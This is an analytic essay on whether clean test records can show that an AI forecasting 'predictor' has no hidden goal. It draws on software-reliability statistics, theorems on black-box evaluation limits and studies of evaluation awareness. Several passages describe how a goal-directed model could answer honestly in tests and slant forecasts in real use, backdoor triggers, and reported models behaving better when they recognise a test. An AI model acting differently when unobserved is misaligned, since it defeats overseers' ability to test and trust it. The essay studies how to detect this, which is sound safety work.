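Kaur's correction for clusters works when the tester knows how strongly the results are correlated. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, ask what an assessor should believe without knowing this. They use a model with two parameters: x, the failure rate per test, and λ, the probability that one failure is immediately followed by another. The tests are independent if λ = x, and failures tend to come in runs if λ is larger. The probability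 of passing all n tests is

(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x / (1 − x))<sup>n − 1</sup>

If tests are independent, a system that fails one test in 10,000 on average has a 1 per cent chance of passing the 46,000 tests needed for 99 per cent confidence. If λ = 0.999, so that failures come in runs of 1,000 on average, that chance rises to 99.5 per cent. At λ = 1, the system either passes all the tests or fails them all, and its chance of passing is 99.99 per cent however many tests there are.

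Salako and Zhao suggest that an unreliable system might have such a record because the tests are too easy or because the judge misses failures. Both could happen with a predictor that has a goal, since the questions may give it no chance to pursue the goal, and the judge may not recognise the result as a failure.

Even a small suspicion of this kind limits what clean tests can establish. Consider a simplified version of an example that Salako and Zhao use. Before testing, an assessor has 75 per cent credence that the failure rate is one in 100,000 and the tests are independent. The assessor gives 20 per cent to a rate just above one in 10,000 with independent tests, and the remaining 5 per cent to the same rate with λ = 1. The credence that the failure rate is below one in 10,000 then changes as follows:

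| Tests without failure | Credence |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 40,000 | 90% |
| 300,000 | 43% |
| 1 million | Less than 0.1% |

A perfect test record can undermine confidence in a system, though this seems absurd. A system with a failure rate of one in 100,000 would fail an average of ten times in a million independent tests. A record with no failures is much easier to explain if the tests could not detect them.

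The collapse happens because the assessor gives no credence to a failure rate of zero. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows that if the system may be perfect, credence rises towards a ceiling instead. With 70 per cent credence in a perfect system and 5 per cent in a bad one with λ = 1, the paper's formula gives a ceiling of about 93 per cent. Further clean tests cannot raise this ceiling, because the same record is almost equally likely under both hypotheses.

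They also find that a system with a few isolated failures can sometimes earn more confidence than one with none, since isolated failures are evidence that failures are not strongly correlated. For a predictor, though, one genuine goal-serving answer would show that it has a goal. Planted failures can show that the judge is working, but not that the questions would have drawn out a goal if the predictor had one.

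### Counting harmful patterns instead of answers

Perhaps a tester should count only a coordinated, harmful pattern of mistakes as a failure, and not a slightly slanted forecast. Bengio and colleagues restrict their safety argument to harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. A predictor would have to make many mistakes that fit together to cause such a harm, and they argue that such predictors are rare.

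They give the example of a predictor that checks a mental-health chatbot's replies before users see them. Causing severe harm to many healthy users would probably require a long period of gradual influence, during which the predictor repeatedly judged harmful replies to be safe. They imagine 100 safety-critical replies to each of 100 users, or 10,000 judgements.

Looking for patterns makes the judge's task easier because it can miss most of the false assurances in a pattern and still detect some. Suppose a harmful pattern contains 10,000 false assurances and the judge catches only one in 1,000. If its misses are independent, the chance that it misses all 10,000 is less than one in 20,000. Even if it also raises one false alarm per 10,000 answers, it would raise about 11 alarms over the harmful pattern, compared with about one over a harmless series of the same length. But if the judge has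 a blind spot for this kind of manipulation, it may still miss every false assurance.

However, this leaves far fewer tests, as it did for runs of the counter. Each test uses 10,000 judgements, so three billion clean answers make up only 300,000 tests, which support only a failure rate below one in 100,000 patterns. The tester must also simulate 100 users who respond to what the chatbot has told them.

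If the harm depends on how the predictor behaves over a whole year of service, each year counts as one test. Setting n = 1 in the exact formula gives 1 − p = 0.05, so one year without a failure supports only the claim that the yearly failure rate is below 95 per cent.

Checking each answer for harm does not avoid this problem. Bengio and colleagues have the scaffold withhold an answer if the predictor estimates that releasing it would raise the log-odds of a specified harm, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by more than a set amount. If 10,000 answers each raise the log-odds by 0.001 and these increases add up, the total increase is 10, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and turns a one-in-a-million risk into a risk of about 2 per cent. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that acceptable answers could combine in this way and set a separate limit for the deployment as a whole. Anyone who uses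 the design would have to establish how the individual risks combine.

A test for harmful patterns also supports a narrower claim than a test for goals. A predictor could pass it while favouring a company, if this caused none of the harms on the tester's list. Many users might be satisfied with that. But for some decisions, such as whether to restart a reactor, a single slanted answer could cause a disaster, so the tester still has to judge answers one at a time.

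## When a predictor behaves differently outside the tests

A clean run of tests bounds the failure rate only if the test questions are a fair sample of those users will ask. Software testers rarely meet this condition exactly, but with an ordinary fault they can usually correct the sample. If an autopilot misreads its sensors in heavy icing and the tests included little icing, the testers can add more. The fault will then appear about as often as icing triggers it, because such a fault does not depend on whether anyone is looking for it.

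A predictor with a goal could behave differently depending on whether it is being tested. Suppose its goal is to raise a company's share price. A slanted forecast can raise the price only if somebody trades on it, so slanting the answer to a test question would gain nothing and could expose the goal to people who are able to retrain the predictor. The predictor would therefore serve its goal best by answering honestly in tests and slanting its forecasts in real use, as far as it can tell the two apart from the input. If the testers find that their questions lack some feature of real ones and add it, the predictor can still use the remaining differences.

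### Hidden conditions

A hidden condition is a feature of the input that is rare in tests and changes how a predictor behaves. Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor that keeps no memory between queries, so it could recognise real use only from the question or its context. For example, it could use a reference to a merger announced this morning, because nobody could have written that into a test last month.

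A hidden condition need not involve recognising tests. For example, a predictor might slant only those forecasts on which more than a billion dollars depend. If testers seldom write such questions, the size of the sum is a hidden condition. Ordinary faults can have hidden conditions too. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) gives the example of a self-driving car that its makers have hardly tested in snow, and whose owner drives through snow on nearly every trip.

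Srivastava describes a hidden condition with two probabilities. A test question meets the condition with probability ε, and a question in real use meets it with probability δ. For the car, ε is close to zero and δ is close to one.

### What random tests can miss

Two hypothetical predictors give the same answers except under the hidden condition. The first never fails. The second always fails under that condition and never otherwise, so its failure rate in real use is δ. A tester asks one of them m randomly drawn test questions and must estimate its failure rate in real use.

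The chance that none of the m questions meets the condition is (1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>. When that happens, the tester sees the same answers from both predictors and has to give both the same estimate. An estimate of zero is right for the first predictor and wrong by δ for the second. For any other estimate, the two errors still add up to at least δ, so the average error over the two predictors is at least δ/2 whenever the tests miss the condition.

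Srivastava's theorem for passive testers, who sample at random, has this form. For at least one of the two predictors, the tester's average error is at least

(δL/4)(1 − ε)<sup>m</sup>

Here L is the difference in harm between an answer given under the condition and any other answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. When L = 1, the bound is half the one just derived, because Srivastava's proof first turns the estimate into a yes-or-no verdict, which loses a factor of two.

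In Srivastava's numerical example, one test question in 1,000 meets the condition. The tester will need 1,000 questions on average to find one, 2,996 for a 95 per cent chance of finding one, and 4,606 for a 99 per cent chance. The rule of three applies again, but now to the frequency of the condition among test questions. After 2,996 clean tests, the tester can claim with 95 per cent statistical confidence that this frequency is below one in 1,000, but the condition may still hold for half of the questions that users ask.

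Tests are much more likely to miss a rarer condition. If one test question in a billion meets it and the tester asks a million, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that none will. Suppose the condition holds for 1 per cent of questions in real use. By the rule of three, a million clean tests would appear to support a failure rate below three in a million. For a service that answers a billion queries a day, that would mean fewer than 3,000 failures a day, but the true number would be 10 million.

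The following table gives the chance that a whole series of tests misses the condition:

| Test questions that meet the condition | 2,996 tests | 1 million tests | 3 billion tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | Almost 0 | Almost 0 |
| 1 in a million | 99.7% | 37% | Almost 0 |
| 1 in a billion | 99.9997% | 99.9% | 5% |
| None | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A large company could afford to run the three billion tests that would probably include a one-in-a-billion condition. But running more tests wouldn't help with the last row. If the condition is a reference to this morning's news, every test written before today will miss it.

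A tester can still bound the failure rate in use by showing that no kind of question is more than k times as common in use as in the tests. The failure rate in use is then at most k times the rate in the tests, so n clean tests support a rate in use below 3k/n. With k = 10, three billion clean tests would support a rate below one in 100 million. But the tester has to justify the value of k, and no finite k exists if the tests leave out a kind of question that comes up in use.

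### When the tester chooses the questions

Srivastava also considers an adaptive tester, who can ask the predictor any question and choose each one based on its earlier answers, because a tester who suspects a goal would not sample at random.

To make this skill useless, Srivastava scatters the hidden condition over all possible inputs by a random rule that the tester does not know. Every new question then has the same chance ε of meeting the condition, however cleverly the tester picks it, and m questions together have a chance of at most mε. The tester's average error in the worst case is at least

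(εL/4)(1 − mε)

With ε at one in a billion, a million questions and L = 1, this comes to about 2.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>. The error is this small, and δ has disappeared from the formula, because, as Srivastava notes, a condition scattered at random is just as rare in real use as in the tests. The predictor in this proof fails about once in a billion queries wherever anyone uses it. So the theorem shows that clever questioning can't find a failure that is extremely rare everywhere, but not that it would miss the more dangerous kind of condition, one that is rare in tests and common in use.

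A predictor with a goal would also be unlikely to fail at random. One that favours a company has reason to slant forecasts about that company, its rivals and its regulators, and a tester can guess which forecasts to check. Kaur's testing campaigns rely on failures following this kind of pattern.

Srivastava proves, under standard but unproven cryptographic assumptions, that somebody with secret information could trigger unsafe behaviour on every query once the predictor is in use, while no tester with realistic computing power could detect it from the answers alone. The danger here comes from a saboteur who builds the trigger and later supplies it. If a goal emerged by accident in training, there would be nobody to supply a trigger, unless the predictor somehow arranged for someone to do so. All these limits apply to testers who see only the answers, and Srivastava treats access to the network's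 internal workings separately.

### Predictors that no test can tell apart

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks whether tests could identify, even in principle, what kind of system is being tested. This is a more basic question than how large a tester's error will be. He writes about alignment, meaning that a system has the aims its designers intended, but his argument applies equally to having no goal.

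Call one hypothesis about the predictor θ and another θ′. For example, θ might be that the predictor is goal-free, and θ′ that it slants its answers when the context mentions this morning's news. A testing procedure produces some record D of questions and answers. The two hypotheses are indistinguishable under that procedure if they give every possible record the same probability:

P<sub>θ</sub>(D) = P<sub>θ′</sub>(D) for every D

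The theorem assumes that the tests cover only a finite set of exchanges, that the predictor's behaviour may depend on signals correlated with being tested, and that two hypotheses agree on every exchange in the tests but differ elsewhere. Under these assumptions, no procedure limited to those exchanges can identify which hypothesis is true. Repeating the same tests a billion times does not help, because both hypotheses predict the same results each time.

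The theorem's conclusion follows almost entirely from the third assumption. If two predictors behave the same way in every test, those tests clearly can't tell them apart. Santos-Grueiro says much the same, and presents the theorem as a conditional result that leaves tests informative about behaviour within the range they cover. The theorem is useful because it makes explicit what an assessor has to rule out, by some means other than more of the same tests, before a clean record can count as evidence that a predictor has no goals.

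He illustrates the theorem with a simulated agent that has to cross a grid containing deadly lava. The test layouts always have guardrails around the bridge, but in use the guardrails are missing half the time. A robust agent avoids the lava either way. A second agent takes a risky shortcut to save steps whenever it finds few guardrails. Over 100,000 test runs each, the robust agent failed in 0.009 per cent of runs and the second agent in 0.008 per cent. In use, the robust agent failed in 0.024 per cent of runs and the second agent in 48 per cent.

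Santos-Grueiro adds a third agent, which needs the guardrails to find its way and blunders without them. This is the equivalent of an ordinary fault, and the theorem covers it too, because tests with guardrails can't distinguish a blunder from a strategy. The remedy in both cases is to remove some guardrails during testing, which is easy because the agent has only one cue to go by and the testers can find out what it is.

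Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to behave in this way. The model had to answer every request with the label "refuse" when instructed that it was under evaluation, and with "comply" when instructed that it was in deployment. It did so every time on new requests. He then reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, and tried 2,880 combinations of reworded instruction and request. Half of the instructions still indicated deployment, but the model answered "comply" only once.

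Somebody who had tested this model with close paraphrases of the right instruction, but never the exact words, would have almost entirely missed its second mode of behaviour. They would still have noticed that something was wrong, because the crude training had left the model giving neither label in two thirds of its answers to those paraphrases.

### How alike the tests and real use would have to be

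The theorem also implies that a predictor can behave differently in tests and in use only to the extent that its inputs differ. Santos-Grueiro bounds the difference in behaviour by √(2I), where I is the information the input carries about whether it comes from a test. If I is zero, the predictor must behave the same in both settings.

Testers can use a simpler version of this bound as a target. When test inputs and real ones are mixed in equal numbers, let a be the share that the best possible method would sort correctly. The failure rates in tests and in use can then differ by at most 2a − 1. If the best method is right 50.5 per cent of the time, the rates can differ by at most one percentage point.

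At a billion queries a day, a failure rate one percentage point higher means 10 million more failures a day. To guarantee that the failure rate in use exceeds the rate in tests by no more than one in a billion, the best possible method of telling test inputs from real ones must be right no more than 50.00000005 per cent of the time. Testers could not confirm that they had achieved this, because measuring such a small advantage over chance would take far more inputs than anybody could collect. More realistic tests help to find many faults, but they do not come close to restoring the bounds for a predictor that might exploit any difference between tests and use.

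### What the theorems leave open

Both papers are preprints, and their arguments concern the worst case. Srivastava acknowledges that his bounds do not imply that typical trained models have hidden conditions. Someone could accept the proofs and still think that a predictor with such conditions is very unlikely.

The proofs also assume that the dangerous predictor agrees perfectly with the safe one whenever the condition is absent. A real network might not, because the same weights produce all its answers, and a goal could influence some of them even when this doesn't serve the goal. If it slanted one test answer in a million, three million tests would have a 95 per cent chance of including a slanted answer, although the judge would still have to recognise it. Santos-Grueiro's broken model is weak evidence that goals can affect answers in this way, since he trained it briefly and made no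 attempt to hide the damage.

Srivastava's attempt to relax a related assumption contains a mistake. The proofs assume that answers under the condition are completely different from safe ones. He introduces a number c to cover answers that are only partly different, with c = 1 as the original case. His new adaptive bound should therefore match the original bound at c = 1, but it contains the factor 1 − c, so it gives zero. The mistake does not affect the main theorems, which are short enough to check by hand.

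Bengio and colleagues argue from how the predictor is trained that it is unlikely to develop a hidden condition. Consequence-invariant training never rewards a predictor for being honest in tests and slanting its answers later. They consider the objection that the network might still develop an inner optimizer, a process within it that pursues an aim nobody rewarded, and reply that predictors with a coordinated, harmful pattern of mistakes are rare at every level of training error.

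This is a reasonable argument for thinking such predictors are rare, but it is weaker when the wrong answers appear only under a hidden condition. Training, like testing, can in practice check a predictor on only some of the possible questions. If the condition is rare among those questions, wrong answers under it would add very little to the training error, so training would do little to remove them. Bengio and colleagues also concede that the network might hold beliefs it can't express in the statements auditors read.

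### Evidence that models can recognise tests

Researchers call a model's ability to distinguish tests from real use evaluation awareness. Much of the early evidence comes from models that mention being tested in their written reasoning. In his talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) reported a rate of 20.6 per cent in experimental models after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful outputs. The rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an earlier model, was 1 to 2 per cent. But Hobbhahn's organisation, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, had also found Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoning about being tested in up to a third of its runs on some tests for scheming. The rate therefore depends heavily on the test, and comparisons between models are weak evidence about the effect of training.

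Measurements of one model at several stages of training are more informative. Anthropic found that the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 20 to 80 per cent during training. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026, in the version published by OpenAI) reports that during reinforcement learning aimed at improving capabilities, OpenAI's o3 and newer models came to reason more about how a task was rewarded, graded or overseen. This happened in games as well as in tests of capability and alignment.

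The rate can also fall. According to Forkast, a trade news site, Apollo found that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested for alignment in 16 per cent of samples, compared with 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The drop is not necessarily reassuring, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, examined six open models with a white-box probe, which reads a network's internal activations instead of its outputs. They built the probe from 16 pairs of short prompts. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user, and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then used the probe to separate real conversations from questions in an honesty benchmark.

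The measure of success was the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test input scores as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The probe scored above 0.7 for all six models at each model's best layer. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to the benchmark contained no sign of awareness, and the answers that did contain one were hardly more likely than the rest to have a strong probe reading. The best layer is a favourable choice, and some layers did worse than chance. Still, the result suggests that counting remarks about tests is a poor way to measure recognition.

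In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked them directly about each one, with questions such as whether the exchange served a practical purpose or measured performance. For each model, they used the questions, up to five out of 20, that best drew out its ability to tell tests from real use. The AUROC ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial families, the newest model did best.

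An AUROC of 0.89 means that, with equal numbers of test and real transcripts, a suitable cut-off would sort at least 76 per cent of them correctly. The target above was 50.00000005 per cent. The comparison is a little unfair, since many of the transcripts come from benchmarks whose designers never tried to disguise them, and a careful tester could make tests harder to recognise. Part of the signal may also be an accident of how the researchers gathered the transcripts. Li and colleagues found that all the models tended to classify conversations with Claude as real use, and that which model was in the conversation explained 11 per cent of the variation in scores for real transcripts.

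*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) replicates test detection in 37 open models and examines whether it reflects genuine awareness or only the format of the questions. A hidden condition could escape testing in either case. A predictor that slanted its answers only when a question lacked the benchmark's format would pass the benchmark, whether or not it had any representation of being tested.

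Most of these measurements concern only whether a model recognises a test, which is harmless if its answers don't depend on that recognition. There is some evidence that they do. Hobbhahn reports that models behaved badly in secret more often when researchers removed their awareness of being tested, and less often when researchers added it. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which changing the internal activations linked to this awareness altered a model's behaviour on safety tests. Some current models, then, behave well in tests partly because they are aware of being tested.

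### From chat models to predictors

All these measurements come from language models, and many come from models that developers had trained to converse or act. A predictor trained differently could also recognise tests but not tend to change its behaviour in response.

The predictor will almost certainly be able to recognise tests. "This question comes from a test" is either true or false, and a predictor good enough to forecast mergers should often be able to estimate its probability. Heidari and colleagues provide some direct evidence. For two of their models, they could examine versions that had learned only to predict text and had not yet been trained to follow instructions. The probe could already separate tests from real use in these versions, though less well than after instruction training. Recognising tests seems to come with learning about the world, and it is no more a sign of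 a goal than being able to forecast the consequences of an answer.

The evidence that models act differently when they recognize a test applies much less well to the predictor. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for satisfying a grader, so the model benefits from working out what the grader scores highly. Bengio and colleagues designed their predictor to avoid this incentive, and also to avoid imitating people who behave better when watched. If developers follow that design, the fact that o3 talked more about graders as its training went on is weak evidence about their predictor. If they take a shortcut and convert an existing chat model, the predictor might inherit whatever that model had learned, and the evidence would be much stronger.

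A predictor also gets fewer cues that it is being tested than a chatbot or an agent does, because it sees only a statement and a context, with no tools to inspect and no grading script to search for. But testing forecasts creates another cue. Testers need to know the outcome to check a forecast, so the quickest method is to ask about past events, while users mostly ask about future ones. A predictor that was honest about the past but slanted its forecasts of the future would pass any test made of settled questions. Testers can remove this cue by asking about future events and waiting for the outcomes, but then they can collect evidence only as fast as the events occur.

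Real use is the best source of realistic test questions. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* argues that simulated deployment can estimate how often a model will misbehave in use better than conventional tests can, although testers still need conventional tests for rare cases. One way to simulate deployment is to take a real conversation, delete the last answer and have the new model write another. Li and colleagues found that the earlier answers, written by a different model, still affected whether the conversation looked real, even when the researchers replaced as many as nine of the last messages.

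This difficulty doesn't arise for a predictor without memory when a query contains no earlier answers. If testers copy a user's question and context exactly, the predictor receives the same input as in real use and has no information that distinguishes the copy from the original. Developers could test a new predictor on all the questions that users put to the previous one. Any slant those questions would have triggered should then appear in the answers, where a judge might notice it. However, the copied questions will be out of date by the time the new predictor goes into service, so they won't mention new events, such as a merger announced that morning.

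## The probability that a predictor has no goal at all

Copying real questions makes tests more realistic, but the result is still an estimate of how often the predictor fails. An assessor could instead ask how likely it is that the predictor has no goal at all. Engineers who assess critical software sometimes ask the same question about faults. They estimate the probability of perfection, which is the credence that a system will never fail in a given way.

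If we count only failures that serve a goal, the probability that a predictor is perfect is our credence that it has no goal. Strictly speaking, a predictor would also be perfect if it had a goal that no question could ever lead it to act on, but such a goal would do no harm.

### Why perfection can be easier to believe than a tiny failure rate

Someone can reasonably believe that a failure rate is zero without being able to show that it is below one in a billion, because the two beliefs have different grounds. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) compares two claims an expert might make. The first is that a system does something simple, has a simple design and has passed formal checks, so its developers may have got it completely right. The second is that a system is too complex to be correct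 and will fail eventually, but that its failure rate is extremely small. Bishop and colleagues think that real experts would be more comfortable with the first claim. To make the second, an expert has to know how rarely a fault will matter without knowing what the fault is.

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, describe a similar attitude among the people they knew who build or approve life-critical software. These people see an extra verification step as raising the chance that no dangerous defect remains, rather than lowering a bound on the failure rate.

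Confidence that a system is perfect is most useful over a long service life, because the chance that the system never fails is at least the probability that it is perfect, however often it is used. In one of Bertolino and Strigini's examples, a manufacturer sells a million cars, and each makes 300 trips a year for ten years. If a critical system fails on average once in a billion trips, the chance of no failure in all three billion trips is only 5 per cent. If an assessor is 90 per cent sure that the system is perfect, that chance is at least 90 per cent.

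The same holds for a predictor that answers a billion queries a day. To have a 90 per cent chance of a year without failure, it would need a failure rate of about 3 in 10 trillion per query. Supporting that rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 28 years of tests without a failure, at a billion tests a day. An assessor who was 90 per cent sure that the predictor had no goal would already have the same assurance of a year without failure.

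Strigini and Povyakalo (2013) point out in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions* that a fault-free product stays fault-free in any setting with the same range of demands. The same is true of a goal-free predictor, but the evidence that it has no goal may come from tests that leave out some kinds of question.

Bertolino and Strigini describe two situations in which more than 90 per cent credence in perfection is plausible. In the first, a program does something very simple, such as comparing a sensor reading with a threshold, in a few lines of very carefully checked code. In the second, the claim concerns only one kind of failure, and a rigorous proof shows that it cannot happen.

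A large neural network is nothing like the first case. It is somewhat closer to the second, because a predictor with no goal can still make any number of mistakes that serve no goal. Bengio and colleagues' arguments about training are meant to exclude only one kind of failure, but they rest on assumptions and are not a proof about a finished network. Bertolino and Strigini warn that even moderate confidence that software is perfect is very hard to obtain, except perhaps for extremely simple programs. A credence of 0.9 that a predictor has no goal is therefore useful for showing how the mathematics works, but nobody has yet justified it.

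### Conservative Bayesian inference

Suppose an assessor starts with credence q that the failure rate is zero. To update q after n clean tests, the assessor would normally also have to say how the remaining credence, 1 − q, is spread over the other possible failure rates. Strigini and Povyakalo doubt that experts can do this well. People are good at judging probabilities when they make many predictions and soon learn the results, as weather forecasters and bookmakers do. An expert in critical software sees few products and seldom learns the true failure rate of the good ones.

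Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the problem by requiring the assessor to state only the parts of the prior that he or she can defend. It then uses the prior that gives the most pessimistic answer among all those that fit these statements.

Bishop and colleagues start with an expert who makes a single claim, such as a 99 per cent chance that the failure rate is below 1 in 2,000 demands. Before any tests, the worst prior consistent with that claim puts 99 per cent of the credence on a rate of exactly 1 in 2,000 and 1 per cent on a system that always fails. The chance of failure on the next demand is then just over 1 per cent. After 50 demands without a failure, the worst-case chance falls to about 1 in 1,700, because a system with a high failure rate would probably have failed by then. It can never fall below 1 in 2,000, since the worst prior gives no credence to a lower rate. If the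 expert also gives some credence, however little, to the system never failing, this lower limit disappears.

Strigini and Povyakalo analyse the case in which the assessor states nothing except q. They prove that the worst prior puts all the remaining credence on a single failure rate, p. After n clean tests, the chance that the next test fails is then

(1 − q) p (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> / (q + (1 − q)(1 − p)<sup>n</sup>)

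The numerator is the chance that the system is imperfect, passes n tests and fails the next one. The denominator is the chance that the system passes n tests.

If p were close to 1, the first few tests would almost certainly have exposed the system. If p were close to 0, the next test would almost certainly go well. The worst value lies in between, at about 1/n, where a system still has a fair chance of passing n tests and is as dangerous as it can be given that it has passed. The quantity p(1 − p)<sup>n</sup> is never more than 1/(e·n), where e is about 2.718, and the denominator is never less than q. This gives a simple bound:

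chance that the next test fails ≤ (1 − q) / (q·e·n)

For q = 0.9 and n = 1,000, the bound is about 4 in 100,000. The zero-failure bound after the same 1,000 tests is 3 in 1,000, which is 73 times as high.

This comparison makes the prior look more powerful than it is, because it sets a limit at 95 per cent statistical confidence against a chance of failure averaged over everything the assessor considers possible. The uniform prior provides a fairer comparison, since it also gives a chance that the next test fails, which after 1,000 clean tests is about 1 in 1,000. The conservative figure is lower than this by a factor of about 24, and the whole of that difference depends on the credence of 0.9. With other starting credences, the formula gives the following results after 1,000 clean tests:

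| Credence in perfection before testing | Worst-case chance that the next test fails |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 in 1,000 |
| 50% | 2.8 in 10,000 |
| 90% | 3.9 in 100,000 |
| 99% | 3.7 in a million |

An assessor who starts with 10 per cent credence in perfection does no better than one with a uniform prior.

The starting credence also matters for longer periods. After a billion clean tests, the uniform prior gave only an even chance of getting through a first day of a billion queries. Strigini and Povyakalo's formula raises that to at least 83 per cent if q is 0.5, and at least 97 per cent if q is 0.9, provided that real queries resemble the test queries. For a year of service, the figure for q = 0.9 falls to about 90 per cent. A billion tests provide little evidence about 365 times as many queries, so the assessor has to rely on the original credence.

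A single failure reduces the credence in perfection to zero. If the assessor has said nothing about how bad an imperfect system might be, the worst-case probability of surviving even one more test also falls to zero. Strigini and Povyakalo consider this an advantage, because people do stop trusting a supposedly faultless product when it fails. This is a problem for a predictor, though, because judges raise false alarms. If reviewers wrongly confirmed one and the assessor accepted their finding, the assessor would lose all confidence in a sound predictor.

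### The credence in a goal after unlimited testing

The worst prior for one question may be far from the worst for another, as Strigini and Povyakalo stress in a footnote. This is crucial for testing whether a predictor has a goal.

In the example with q = 0.9 and 1,000 tests, the worst prior puts the remaining 10 per cent on a failure rate of about 1 in 1,000. Most systems with that rate would fail at least one of the tests, so passing them all raises the credence in perfection from 90 to 96 per cent. But if the prior had put that 10 per cent on a failure rate of one in a trillion, passing would have left the credence in perfection at almost exactly 90 per cent.

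Bishop and colleagues made this mistake when they used the prior that is worst for predicting the next failure to calculate the credence in perfection, and called the result conservative. On their calculation, enough failure-free tests bring that credence arbitrarily close to certainty. In the doctoral thesis *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-based Systems*, Zhao (2016) finds the prior that is actually worst for the credence in perfection, and it gives a much less encouraging result.

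Suppose the assessor gives 90 per cent credence to perfection, 5 per cent to failure rates above 1 in 1,000, and 5 per cent to rates between zero and 1 in 1,000. In the worst case, all of the last 5 per cent is on rates barely above zero, which no test is likely to reveal. The credence in perfection is then 92.9 per cent after 1,000 clean tests and 94.7 per cent after 10,000. Further clean tests leave it at 94.7 per cent, because 0.9/0.95 is about 0.947.

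For ordinary software this limit hardly matters in practice, because the remaining doubt is about systems that fail too rarely for anyone ever to see. But a predictor that fails only under a hidden condition, or that slants its answers in a way the judge cannot recognise, may pass every test and still fail often in real use.

The same reasoning can be put in terms of goals. The calculation below is not in Zhao's thesis, but it needs only Bayes' rule and has the same form as the limit found there. Let g be the assessor's credence, before testing, that the predictor has a goal. Let s be the share of such predictors that would pass every test of the kind the assessor is using, however many there were. The assessor therefore gives credence 1 − g to a predictor without a goal, gs to one with a goal that the tests will never expose, and g(1 − s) to one with a goal that they will expose sooner or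 later. As clean tests accumulate, the third possibility disappears. The credence that the predictor has a goal falls towards

gs / (1 − g + gs)

and never goes below it. With g = 0.1 and s = 0.1, this is 0.01/0.91, or about 1.1 per cent. Other values give these limits:

| Credence in a goal before testing | s = 100% | s = 50% | s = 10% | s = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33% | 9.1% | 1.0% |
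| 10% | 10% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 1% | 0.50% | 0.10% | 0.01% |

The formula is simpler in terms of odds. An unlimited number of clean tests multiplies the odds that the predictor has a goal by s, so if s is 0.1 the odds can fall by at most a factor of ten. This is a worthwhile improvement, and it may not take many tests. Suppose that g and s are both 0.1, and that the predictors that the tests can expose fail once in 1,000 queries. The credence in a goal is then 4.6 per cent after 1,000 clean tests and 1.1 per cent after 10,000, and another three billion tests would make no noticeable difference.

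To reach a credence of one in a billion that the predictor has a goal, an assessor whose g is 0.1 would need an s of about 9 in a billion. Before testing began, the assessor would have to be practically certain that the tests would expose any goal the predictor might have. If s is 0.1, the assessor would have to start with a g of about one in 100 million, so nearly all the confidence would come from somewhere other than the tests.

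Despite this limit, an assessor who started with q = 0.9 can put the chance that the next test fails at no more than about 4 in 100 billion after a billion clean tests. But if g and s are both 0.1, and predictors that have a goal but pass every test would slant one answer in 100 in real use, the chance that the next real answer is slanted is 1 per cent of 1.1 per cent, or about 1 in 9,000.

### Where the two numbers could come from

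An assessor might try to estimate g from experience with similar systems. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* interprets the probability that a piece of software is imperfect as the frequency with which software of that size and function, developed by the same methods, turns out to be imperfect. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues use the operating records of earlier systems in this way in *Conservative Claims for the Probability of Perfection of a Software-based System*.

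By the rule behind the zero-failure bound, an assessor would need 29 comparable predictors, all known to be goal-free, to claim with 95 per cent statistical confidence that fewer than one in ten such predictors have a goal. Bertolino and Strigini note that there are usually too few earlier programs, and too little reason to think them similar to the new one, to support a high probability of perfection. Nobody has finished a predictor of the kind that Bengio and colleagues propose, so there are no earlier examples to draw on.

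Nobody could be certain that the 29 earlier predictors were goal-free. Strigini and Povyakalo face the same problem with ordinary software, where nobody can be certain that a past product had no faults, only that it stood up to scrutiny and ran for a long time without trouble. They credit such a product with a failure rate close to zero instead of exactly zero, which is nearly as good for predicting its behaviour. This does not help much with goals, because if the 29 predictors all passed tests with the same blind spot, and nobody noticed any slanted answers they gave in use, their record would look clean whether or not they had goals.

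The other possible source for g is how developers built the predictor. Consequence-invariant training is a good reason to lower g, but it is hard to say by how much. Software engineers have the same difficulty with methods they have used for decades. Strigini and Povyakalo say there is no scientific basis for claiming that a particular set of precautions will keep a failure rate below a particular threshold. They find it more sensible to treat the precautions as evidence of perfection, but acknowledge that the data needed to turn this into a number are not widely available. Rushby (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, proposed experiments to check whether confidence in fault-freeness, based on compliance with standards, leads to conservative predictions.

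For ordinary faults, s is closely related to testability, which Bertolino and Strigini (1996) define in *Acceptance Criteria for Critical Software Based on Testability Estimates and Test Results* as the probability that a program will fail a test if it contains a fault. If an assessor knew that any faulty program would fail at least one test in 1,000, s would be zero, and 20,000 clean tests would nearly prove that the program had no faults. Strigini and Povyakalo object that assessors usually cannot establish such a minimum, because they would have to show that faults with even lower failure rates are impossible, and those are the faults testers are least likely to see.

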